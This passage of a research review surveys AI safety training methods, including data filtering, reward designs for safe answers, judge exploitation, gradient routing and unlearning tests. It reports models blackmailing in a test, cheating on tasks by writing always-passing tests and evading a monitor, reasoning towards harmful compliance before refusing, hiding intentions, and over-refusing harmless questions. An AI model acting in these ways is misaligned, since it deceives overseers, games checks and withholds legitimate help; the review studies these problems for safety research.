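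In a last step, similar to Korbak's labels, the researchers scattered a warning marker through harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes, a search procedure drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that marker. This step brought compliance down to 8.4%. Adding the marker only during fine-tuning left compliance at about 30%.

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model which has never seen unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it. The five-point rise from filtering is weak evidence for this. They also say that training only on the safest text risks a significant loss of factual coverage. A less capable model may simply be worse at retaining its safety training. The gains from the added material are larger and more convincing, since the models saw explicit examples of the behaviour the researchers wanted.

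O'Brien and colleagues tested how well Maini's models resisted deliberate attack. They fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on 250 new requests. On average, versions of the filtered model were only slightly harder to corrupt than those of the unfiltered one. The filtered versions were also especially vulnerable to prompts that began with worked examples of compliance. These findings are consistent with Maini's result, because mathematics problems weaken refusals by accident, while the harmful examples, which an attacker with the weights would choose, teach compliance directly.

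### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data also contains much writing about AI, from science fiction about villainous AIs to research papers on how models might deceive their developers. A model that learns from this writing what an AI assistant is like may behave the same way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, and its baseline started from the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*.

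For the filtered model, they used word lists to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories about hostile non-human minds, which cut 9.3% of the main pretraining data. For two other models, they kept all the original text and added about 1% generated documents, such as news articles, stories and textbook chapters. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

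The test consists of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the AI's own values. The generated documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effects would carry over. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

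| Pretraining data | Scenarios with related documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The results in the first column could partly reflect preparation for the test, since each scenario had thousands of documents on similar situations, but the results on the held-back scenarios largely address that concern.

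The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is much weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is close to chance, and the 51% doesn't show a clear tendency toward misconduct. The bad examples made no difference on the held-back scenarios.

The benefit of the good examples persisted after post-training. All the models received the same fine-tuning on example answers, followed by DPO. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The model with bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one, which fits Li's finding that early exposure can make a fault easier to correct. However, the safety data in post-training mostly concerned toxicity and misuse, while the scenarios concerned deception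 and the pursuit of power. Post-training aimed at those problems might have closed more of the gap.

Developers may not need to retrain a model from scratch to use this method. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, the finished model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. The added documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four points. The team could do only one run per condition, so some of that loss may be due to chance.

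The scenarios measure which action a model picks for an AI assistant in a short question, and they provide little evidence of what the model would do in a long task with real tools. The good examples also failed to prevent the kind of broad misbehaviour seen in models fine-tuned on insecure code.

### Why filtering example answers can fail

Developers often have an existing model, the teacher, write the example answers for post-training, and then train a new model, the student, on them. These answers matter for safety because, according to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, most of the safety-relevant traits of its Gemini models come from pretraining and example answers together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on example answers.) If the student picks up a bad habit, developers can delete the answers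 that show it, but a follow-up post, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that this often works surprisingly badly.

The researchers studied three traits that Gemini had and some other models lacked. Gemini expressed distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong. It doubted that the year was really 2026. And in a contrived test scenario, it sometimes resorted to blackmail. The post considers several reasons why such traits might survive a filter:

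- The filter may miss mild versions of the trait, which the student then generalises to stronger ones.
- The student may work out from all the answers what sort of assistant would write them. If the remaining answers still suggest an assistant with the trait, the student acquires it. Answers that identify the assistant as Gemini may also call up a character the model learned about in pretraining.
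- The questions may not cover the situation in which the trait appears, so the student falls back on habits from pretraining. An odd selection of questions might also teach something odd by itself.
- Pretraining may have fixed the trait so firmly that no example answers would remove it.
- The answers may carry the trait in a form that no reader could notice, an effect called subliminal learning.

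In an example of subliminal learning that Willison (2025) reproduces, a teacher model with a preference for owls only continues lists of numbers such as 693, 738, 556. A student trained on these numbers names the owl as its favourite animal, whereas the same model without that training names the dolphin. Anthropic found that language models asked to look for the hidden traits in the data could not reliably detect them, and its researchers saw no sign of them when they read many examples. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the trait depends on patterns specific to one network rather than on the meaning of the text. Rewording the prompts or mixing answers from several teachers also mostly suppresses the effect.

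To narrow down the causes in Gemini, the researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 questions from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and varied which model wrote the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. With the original answers in Olmo's data, which came from other models, both traits largely disappeared, and answers from two further models gave similar results. The answers were therefore the main cause of these two traits. Distress depended more on which questions the training included than on which model answered them.

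The most informative experiment compared deleting answers with replacing them. To study doubts about the date, the researchers picked out the 734 questions where an answer mentioned a date. When they replaced Gemini's answers to these questions with Olmo's and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, the student no longer doubted the date. When they deleted these questions instead, the student's doubts hardly changed. The pattern was the same for blackmail, with 540 questions that involved role-play. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to play roles, and that this inclination passes to the student.

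Subliminal learning in its known form is an unlikely explanation, because the traits passed between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are different base models. The post leaves open whether the student inferred a whole character from the remaining answers or learned from mild versions of the trait that had not been removed. Under either explanation, deleting an answer leaves the student to infer what to do from the remaining evidence, while replacing it shows the student what to do. This fits Tice's finding that good examples helped more than filtering.

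The model also picked up the blackmail trait easily. The 10,000 questions included 89 from a safety dataset that either Gemini or the Olmo teachers had refused to answer. Using Gemini's answers for those 89 and Olmo's for the rest was enough to increase blackmail. A filter would have little reason to delete refusals of harmful requests, because they look like good behaviour.

### Facts and propensities

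O'Brien and colleagues tried to explain why filtering worked so well for biology when it looked unhelpful or worse in Li's and Maini's experiments. Li and Maini both suggested that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this applies only to a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, and that filtering can durably keep a model from having precise knowledge.

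The hypothesis is wrong if it means that filtering cannot change a propensity. Filtering cut toxic output by more than half in Welbl's experiment, came close to the best method in Korbak's, and reduced bad choices by about a third in Tice's. The hypothesis fits the evidence better as a claim that the change doesn't last long under pressure. Welbl's filtered models often produced toxic text when the prompt was toxic, and Maini's filtered model lost its safer behavior when it was given worked examples or fine-tuned on harmful answers.

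The difference makes sense, because an attacker has to supply very little to restore a propensity. A model trained without insults has still seen nearly all the words used in them, and a few examples are enough to teach it to put those words together as insults. To restore missing details about a virus in the same way, the attacker would already have to know them.

The effect of adding text also differs between the two cases. Tice's study and *Deep Ignorance* share an unfiltered baseline, and their filters removed similar amounts of text. In the biology experiments, nearly all of the effect came from removing text, and adding false documents brought no clear benefit. In the experiments on AI conduct, adding good documents had a much larger effect than removal. One would expect this if a model's conduct depends on the balance of examples in its training data, while its knowledge of a fact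 depends on whether the fact appears there at all.

Other results fit the hypothesis less well. Worked examples were also among the more effective attacks on the filtered biology models, so weakness to them isn't limited to models filtered for propensities. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions although it knew almost no medicine, so a model doesn't always need to understand a subject to learn to avoid it. The experiments also differ in model size, filter and type of attack. A stricter test would remove both a body of facts and a propensity from the same training data and attack the resulting model in the same ways.

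Some material can affect both what a model knows and how it tends to behave. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may still want to filter out detailed descriptions of how they monitor a model's written reasoning, because a model could use them to work out when someone is watching. O'Brien's hypothesis predicts that a filter would keep such precise facts about AI from the model. Whether the model would try to evade monitoring depends on its propensities, and the evidence favours adding good examples to shape those.

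## Experiments with rewards for safe answers

Good examples show a model what to do in the situations they cover, whereas reward training needs only a rule for scoring the model's own answers. A model can maximise a reward for safety alone by refusing every request, so developers also score helpfulness. The rule that combines the two scores affects which answer the model learns to give.

### Adding, multiplying and setting a limit

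The safety score comes from a judge, which may be a classifier trained on human labels or a general language model with a written policy in its prompt. A second judge usually scores helpfulness. Suppose a user asks how thieves steal modern cars. The model could give working instructions, describe known methods in general terms with advice on prevention, or simply refuse. The table shows invented safety and helpfulness scores from 0 to 1 for each answer, and combines them either by adding them, with three different weights on safety, or by multiplying them.

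| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum, safety × 0.3 | Sum, safety × 1 | Sum, safety × 10 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Overview | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.5 | 9.6 | 0.54 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 0.10 |

With addition, the weight on safety determines which of the three answers scores highest. It is the instructions if the weight is below about 0.44, the overview if it is between that and 5, and the refusal if it is above 5. The right range depends on the scores, so a weight that works for car theft may be wrong for a question about medicines.

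Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores doesn't require choosing a weight, and an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward however helpful it is. But multiplication can still reward a mild violation more than a safe answer. An overview that included one usable detail might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety. Its reward would be 0.63, higher than the clean overview's 0.54.

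A developer can also maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. If every answer must have a safety score of at least 0.8, the overview wins, and if the minimum is 0.95, only the refusal is left. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, started from a limit on every single answer. This is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average harm ≤ limit

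A limit on average harm still allows some harmful answers. Suppose harm in the example is 1 minus safety and the limit is 0.2. The overview's harm is 0.1, so the ideal model gives working instructions 11% of the time and the overview 89% of the time, which raises average harm to the limit.

To enforce the limit, the training program multiplies the harm score by a weight and subtracts the result from the helpfulness score. It raises the weight while average harm is above the limit and lowers it while average harm is below. Safe RLHF is therefore a form of addition in which the weight changes during training. In the example, the weight would settle near 0.44, where the instructions and the overview get equal combined scores.

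The two scores come from separate human judgments. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they didn't have to decide which matters more. For a question about how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. The harm score is negative for safe answers, so very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others.

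After three rounds of this training, human evaluators rated a 7-billion-parameter model as both more helpful and less harmful. The team also reports that the training balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than using a fixed weight, a method it loosely calls "reward shaping."

Meeting the limit during training does not guarantee that the finished model meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) makes this criticism and replaces the average limit with one that the model must meet with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, which constrains the whole distribution of harm scores so that a good average can't hide a few very bad answers.

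### From rewarding refusals to rewarding safe answers

OpenAI used addition in an earlier method. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted finer control than human ratings gave them. When annotators ranked answers to users who mentioned self-harm, for example, some favoured answers with a US hotline number, which would not help people elsewhere. The researchers broke their policy into simple statements that a language model could check, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". The total reward is the ordinary helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of the checker's probabilities for these statements:

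total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

They fitted the weights to generated answers whose correct ranking followed from the policy, and needed people to label only 518 answers. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the method scored 97.1, compared with 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful and 91.7 for one trained on human safety ratings. The researchers attribute much of the difference between the two safety methods to over-refusal. The method depends on a capable checker. The largest model they tried judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%.

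These rules still sort requests into ones to refuse and ones to answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can fail in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before it answers), for the electrical details of setting off a firework charge from a distance, and o3 answered in full. When they reworded the request to sound slightly more suspicious, o3 refused, although the request was for the same information. Its training had tied refusal to the apparent intent of the question instead of the content of the answer.

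Their alternative scores the answer, and it uses multiplication:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 if the answer fully follows the written policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and in between for borderline cases. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering safe alternatives or clearly explaining why the model is declining. A refusal can therefore earn a high reward only if it is informative.

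Before this stage, the model learns from example answers to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, which had depended on whether the user was asking for instructions. The new policy considers whether the answer would make harm materially easier, although the model should still refuse anyone who states a harmful purpose.

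Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training, which used refusals for one and safe completions for the other. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the first released model to use the method. These two also differ in design, training data and general ability, so only the first comparison isolates the effect of the reward.

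In the controlled pair, safe completions made answers safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear. Safety changed little on harmless and malicious prompts, though it fell slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The researchers graded the helpfulness of the safe answers on a scale from 1 to 4. In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it sounds, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply that only adds safety advice scores 2.

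Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy gave more independent evidence. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Rated the more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining mistakes were also milder. Reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers in the controlled comparison and to half as many in the comparison of released models. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The controlled models were equally safe on these prompts, but the one trained on safe completions scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Multiplication would tend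 to make mistakes milder, because a slight violation loses part of the reward and a severe one loses all of it.

### Rewards for models that reason before answering

A reasoning model learns to consider a request before it replies only if the reward favours doing so. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts alone and rewarded harmless answers. The reward soon reached its maximum, the replies became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless questions too. For a question about Molotov cocktails, a refusal, a blank reply and an irrelevant remark that cocktails are sweet would all have earned the full reward, so the model gained nothing by reasoning.

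Their method, called TARS, avoids this collapse by mixing in harmless prompts and scoring the two kinds separately:

- For a harmful prompt, a moderation service rates the answer for categories such as violence and hate. The reward is 1 if the highest harm rating is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that rating.
- For a harmless prompt, a general reward model scores how well the answer does the task.
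- Either reward becomes zero if the reply does not keep its reasoning separate from its answer.

This design never weighs safety against helpfulness within one answer, but someone has to label the prompts in advance. The balance between safety and helpfulness depends on the mix of prompts. As the share of harmful prompts rose from 10% to 90%, the models became safer, refused more harmless requests and reasoned less. Adding harmless prompts that sound dangerous reduced refusals without making the models less safe. Using a general reward model on the harmful prompts gave a similar trade-off between safety and refusals, but a narrower range of options.

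Across the mixtures, TARS gave a better trade-off than training on example answers, preference training with DPO, or the same reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In one attack, a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works. TARS resisted this attack in 94% of properly formatted replies, compared with 73% for a model trained on example answers. Reinforcement learning without reasoning also did better overall than training on example answers with reasoning, which tended to teach responses specific to the training prompts.

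*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the safety judge with a simple program that looks for set phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". A refusal raises the reward if the prompt is harmful and lowers it if the prompt is harmless. On harmless prompts, an answer also earns a bonus if it is more helpful than the average of several attempts. No one grades the reasoning, and training takes fewer than 200 steps. The table shows how often the rewriting attack succeeded and how often the models refused harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

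| Model | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Harmless questions refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 67.7% → 4.6% | 11.1% → 8.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 10.8% → 0.6% | 11.1% → 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44.4% → 0.2% | 3.7% → 6.9% |

Zhang and colleagues say the method makes models safer without making them less useful. That holds for the two smaller models, but the largest refused almost twice as many harmless questions as before. With circuit breaking instead, the same model refused only 1.1% of harmless questions and the attack succeeded 0.4% of the time, but the model complied with more of the plain harmful requests. When the researchers removed the bonus for helpfulness, the models stayed safe but lost general ability.

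*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale that runs from a direct answer, through a partial answer with a useful alternative, to a reply that scolds the user and refuses even safe related requests. A yes-or-no check for refusal would miss an improvement from scolding to a polite refusal, because it treats all refusals alike.

TARS and AlphaAlign both score safety from the final answer, so the reasoning before it can still be harmful. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, found models that worked towards complying with a harmful request in their reasoning and then refused in their answer. Anyone who can read the reasoning may get what the answer withholds. The mismatch grew when an attacker wrote the first part of the reasoning, which is called prefilling. Their method,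 SARA, rewards both parts of the reply to a harmful prompt:

reward = ½ × (safety of reasoning × earliness) + ½ × safety of answer

To measure earliness, a language model identifies the first sentence in the reply that both recognises the harm and begins to refuse or move to a safer course. If 4 of the reply's 20 sentences come before it, earliness is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. If no sentence qualifies, earliness is zero and the reply can receive at most half the maximum reward. For harmless prompts, the more the reply refuses, the lower the reward.

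The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with parts of this reward and with the full reward, then tested the model on harmful prompts with prefilled reasoning.

| What the reward covered | Reasoning that recognised the harm | Safe final answers |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.4% | 87.9% |
| Final answer only | 57.8% | 99.4% |
| Safety of the reasoning only | 64.2% | 99.4% |
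| Early recognition only | 71.6% | 93.3% |
| All of SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% |

SARA improved the reasoning most, but unsafe final answers were about four times as common as with the answer-only reward, at 2.6% against 0.6%. On borderline harmless questions, SARA raised the model's helpfulness score from 67.6 to 91.2, while the answer-only reward left it at 67.0. SARA did not have this advantage with a 14-billion-parameter model, which started at 97.8 and ended at 96.8 with SARA and 99.6 with the answer-only reward.

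The gain in reasoning is also hard to interpret because the same kind of judge scored early recognition for both the reward and the test. The model may have learned to write the sentence that this kind of judge scores highly. Yang and colleagues describe a related finding that light pressure on a model's visible reasoning may help, but heavy penalties for bad reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions behind harmless-looking text.

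### Answers that exploit the judge

Every design so far relies on a judge or a program that makes mistakes, and reward training can steer a model towards answers that the judge wrongly passes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem for Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled as harmful. It never confidently flagged a harmless answer, so a model could exploit its confident errors only by giving harmful answers.

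Other judges miss many of the same harmful answers. Two open safety classifiers missed a similar share of the harmful answers, and each missed about half of the 30 that Jev had missed. If the errors were independent, one of the classifiers would have missed only about three of those 30. Adding a second judge therefore gives less protection than one would expect from its accuracy.

The researchers then used Jev to train Llama 3.1 8B with several rewards. One reward equaled 1 minus the probability of harm. Another was 1 if that probability was below 50% and 0 otherwise. In every version, the model also lost reward for refusing harmless prompts. The table gives the results of two training runs for each reward.

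| Reward | Harmful requests that succeeded | Borderline harmless questions refused | Preferred to the original model on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Judge's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Yes-or-no verdict | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |

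Training with the yes-or-no verdict shifted harmful answers toward ones that Jev missed, although these figures make the verdict look like a weaker but working safety reward. Lee and colleagues found this by using another judge, which had no part in the reward, to count the harmful answers that Jev confidently judged safe. With the yes-or-no verdict, these answers rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. With the probability reward, they fell in all 11 runs across two models, and in the main run they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. They still usually became a larger share of the remaining harmful answers, because training removed the harm that Jev detected faster than the harm it missed.

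One likely reason is that a yes-or-no verdict gives the same reward to an answer with a 49% probability of harm as to one with 1%, so the model gets no extra reward for making an answer safer once it is below the cutoff. The training method also learns by comparing eight answers to the same prompt. Under the yes-or-no verdict, all eight answers got the same reward for 92% of harmful prompts, so the model could learn nothing from those prompts. When the reward used the probability instead, this happened for 70% to 75% of harmful prompts.

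When the researchers replaced Jev with one of the open classifiers, they found another sign of exploitation in one of two runs. Many of the suspect answers opened with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. One of the two measuring judges failed to flag most of these, so a developer using only that judge would have seen no problem.

The absolute amounts are less certain than their direction. Two people labelled a sample of answers from runs with the probability reward. Of the answers that the measuring judge had flagged and Jev had confidently passed, only 13.3% were harmful by the final labels. The two people often disagreed with each other, and they did not check the runs with the yes-or-no verdict. Two stronger language models caught only one of the ten confidently passed answers in the sample that were harmful by the final labels, so sending doubtful cases to a better judge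 would still let harmful answers through.

Over-refusal also returned. With the probability reward, Qwen2.5 7B went from refusing 18% of borderline harmless questions to refusing 48% in one run and 77% in the other, despite the penalty for refusals. Such a large difference between runs of the same method is a reason to be cautious about small gaps in the other experiments.

### Separating the bad behaviour instead of penalising it

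If a penalty can teach a model to evade the judge, a developer might use the judge's verdicts outside the reward. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They used gradient routing during reinforcement learning to control which weights each training example changes. They studied cheating on tasks rather than dangerous answers, but an imperfect judge poses the same problem in both cases.

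In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returned a solution and a program to test it, and earned the reward if the solution passed the test. The model could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The researchers limited themselves to a monitor that detected only the first kind of cheating.

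With no safeguard, the model learned to write worthless tests in most of its attempts. A penalty for detected cheating stopped this completely, but the model then learned to delete the rule about repeated numbers in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who saw only the monitor's reports would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

The routing method, called GRAFT, works as follows:

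1. The developer adds two sets of new weights to the model, one to keep and one to delete later, and freezes the original weights.
2. The model attempts tasks with both sets switched on, and the monitor's verdict never changes the reward.
3. Attempts that the monitor flags change only the set that the developer will delete. All other attempts change both sets.
4. Some training uses only the set to be kept, on separate programming problems where cheating is impossible, so that the model learns to work without the other set.
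5. After training, the developer deletes the second set.

Before the deletion, the model cheated with worthless tests in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, it hardly cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the original model on a version that didn't allow cheating. The routing was essential, because when the researchers let every attempt change both sets and then deleted one, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts.

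The undetected kinds of cheating may never have appeared because the model was already earning full reward from the detected kind, so other kinds couldn't raise its reward. This can't explain all of the results, because in some of six small test environments the model used undetected kinds throughout training, yet deletion still reduced them. Ward and colleagues suggest that the set to be deleted may also absorb part of what the model learns from undetected cheating, but they call their evidence for this weak.

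They also tried routing with example solutions instead of rewards, on a 32-billion-parameter model. Half of the examples contained cheating, and a fifth of the cheating examples had labels. The model trained with routing never cheated on 99 new programming tasks, even when a prompt told it to. With the same prompt, a model trained on perfectly filtered examples cheated on about 30% of the tasks, the same as the original model. Perfect filtering avoided teaching the model to cheat but did not reduce its existing tendency to do so. Without that prompt, GRAFT had no clear advantage over most of the other methods. Each result comes from one training run.

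Routing often taught the intended task less well than a penalty did, partly because some useful skills ended up in the weights that the developer later deleted. In some settings the model cheated so consistently before the deletion that it had no honest attempts to learn from. The researchers also chose tasks where penalties fail and gave their monitors simple, fixed blind spots, so the experiments don't show how often penalties fail in practice, or how well routing would work with a language model as the monitor.

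### The knowledge behind the safer answers

Almost none of these experiments tests whether a model has lost the knowledge behind its harmful answers. They measure how often it gives harmful answers and how often it refuses harmless questions, either by default or under attack. When they do test knowledge, they check whether the model has kept its general knowledge. AlphaAlign lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 to 2.1 points, and SARA changed scores on a harder version of MMLU by less than one point. These results give little evidence about whether a model has lost a narrow body of dangerous facts, since losing it would barely affect scores on such broad tests.

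The designs of these methods give no reason to expect a model to forget what it knows. A model trained on safe completions has to give a correct overview while leaving out the operational details, which is easier if it knows the subject. *AlphaAlign* is based on the premise that pretraining has already taught the model to recognise harmful requests, and that the reward only brings this ability out. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* pursues the same balance of helpfulness and harm without any training. It adjusts the choice of words while the model writes and leaves the weights unchanged, so the model cannot have forgotten anything.

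The learned behaviour can also carry over poorly to new attacks. Zhou and colleagues tested an attack that they had not used in training, which manipulates the model's reasoning. SARA raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of safe answers under this attack from 16% to 52%, so almost half were still unsafe. Harmful requests unlike those in training can still draw on what the model learned in pretraining.

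## Tests of whether suppressed knowledge is still there

Retraining that brings back a suppressed ability may have uncovered hidden knowledge or taught it again. A test from 2024 separates the two possibilities.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948. The information is gone only if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from chance, had the true answer been 1949. Nobody can check that directly, so they approximate it as follows:

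1. The developer collects facts that the model knows and that are independent, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. An unlearning method suppresses all of them.
3. The evaluator retrains the model on a random four fifths of the facts.
4. The evaluator tests the model on the remaining fifth.

The retraining can't have taught the model the held-out facts, so if the model gets them right again, they were still in the weights and the retraining only undid whatever was suppressing them.

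Suppose there are 1,000 facts, each tested with a four-option question. The evaluator retrains on 800 and tests on 200. The original model, after the same retraining, gets 160 of the 200 right. The unlearned model gets 56 right before retraining, close to the 50 expected from guessing, and 148 afterwards. Deeb and Roger's measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of original model after the same retraining

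Here the rate is 148/160, or 92.5%, so most of the facts were only hidden. If the unlearned model had got 54 right after retraining, the rate would have been 34%, although the model would have been doing little better than guessing. Guessing alone would be expected to get 50 right, so in this example the rate would rarely fall much below 31% (50/160). Subtracting those 50 from both the numerator and the denominator gives 89% in the first case and 4% in the second.

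Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, retraining it on 628 facts and holding out 157. They used three sets of questions, one about the years of 20th-century events, one from MMLU, and one from WMDP. They kept only 785 of 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP because many seemed to share information. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and training that raises the loss on the facts to be forgotten.

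For knowledge from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% when used in a version that did little damage to other knowledge. Even when the researchers made RMU strong enough to lower accuracy on the retain questions to 25%, accuracy on the held-out years was still high after retraining.

The result was different for facts that the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birth years of invented people, then tried to make it forget them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, that is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the test doesn't always find hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and warn that testing unlearning methods on newly taught facts may make them look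 better than they are. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the data. Retraining did restore the birth years when the researchers used an earlier version of the data that had a few duplicate names.

A positive result in this test is much stronger evidence than a negative one, because if each fact is hidden separately, undoing some of the hiding might leave the rest in place. The researchers built a model to approximate this by suppressing some birthdays while preserving others from the same set. Retraining raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays from 35% to 83%, which suggests the test can still work in such cases, though the example is artificial. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into separate pieces.

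### Later results on unlearning

Other researchers have mostly confirmed that unlearning hides knowledge rather than removing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that altered an unlearned model's internal activity without changing its weights. The model's score on the WMDP biology benchmark rose to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Because the attack involved no retraining, the model could not have relearned the answers.

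*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports a test of well-known unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. The researchers retrained the model on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested it on 255 others. Some methods slowed recovery, but none prevented it once they had tried enough training settings. They used nearly the whole question set, including the overlapping questions that Deeb and Roger removed, so some of the recovery may have been new learning.

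Newer unlearning methods reduce how much knowledge a model recovers through retraining. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), retraining on 60 samples brought a model's WMDP biology accuracy to 63% after a standard unlearning method, but only to 36% when the method included an extra defence. Sixty samples can contain only a small part of what the questions cover, so most of the recovery to 63% probably came from hidden knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports less recovery, on WMDP and on Deeb and Roger's set of years, when unlearning targets parts of the model's internal activity that earlier methods neglected.

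The most favourable result comes from *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026). Its method suppressed four topics one after another in three models, and the suppressed knowledge did not return when the researchers retrained the models on harmless text. That is a mild test, since an attacker would choose text more likely to restore the knowledge.

Studies disagree about which retraining text best restores forgotten knowledge. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, identified closeness of topic as the main factor. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that the form of the sentences matters more. Sentences about other people in the same format restored the forgotten facts, while text about the same people in a different format did not. If that is right, Deeb and Roger's test gives hidden facts a good chance of coming back, because it uses the same format for retraining and testing.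 An evaluator who retrains on text in an unsuitable format could wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

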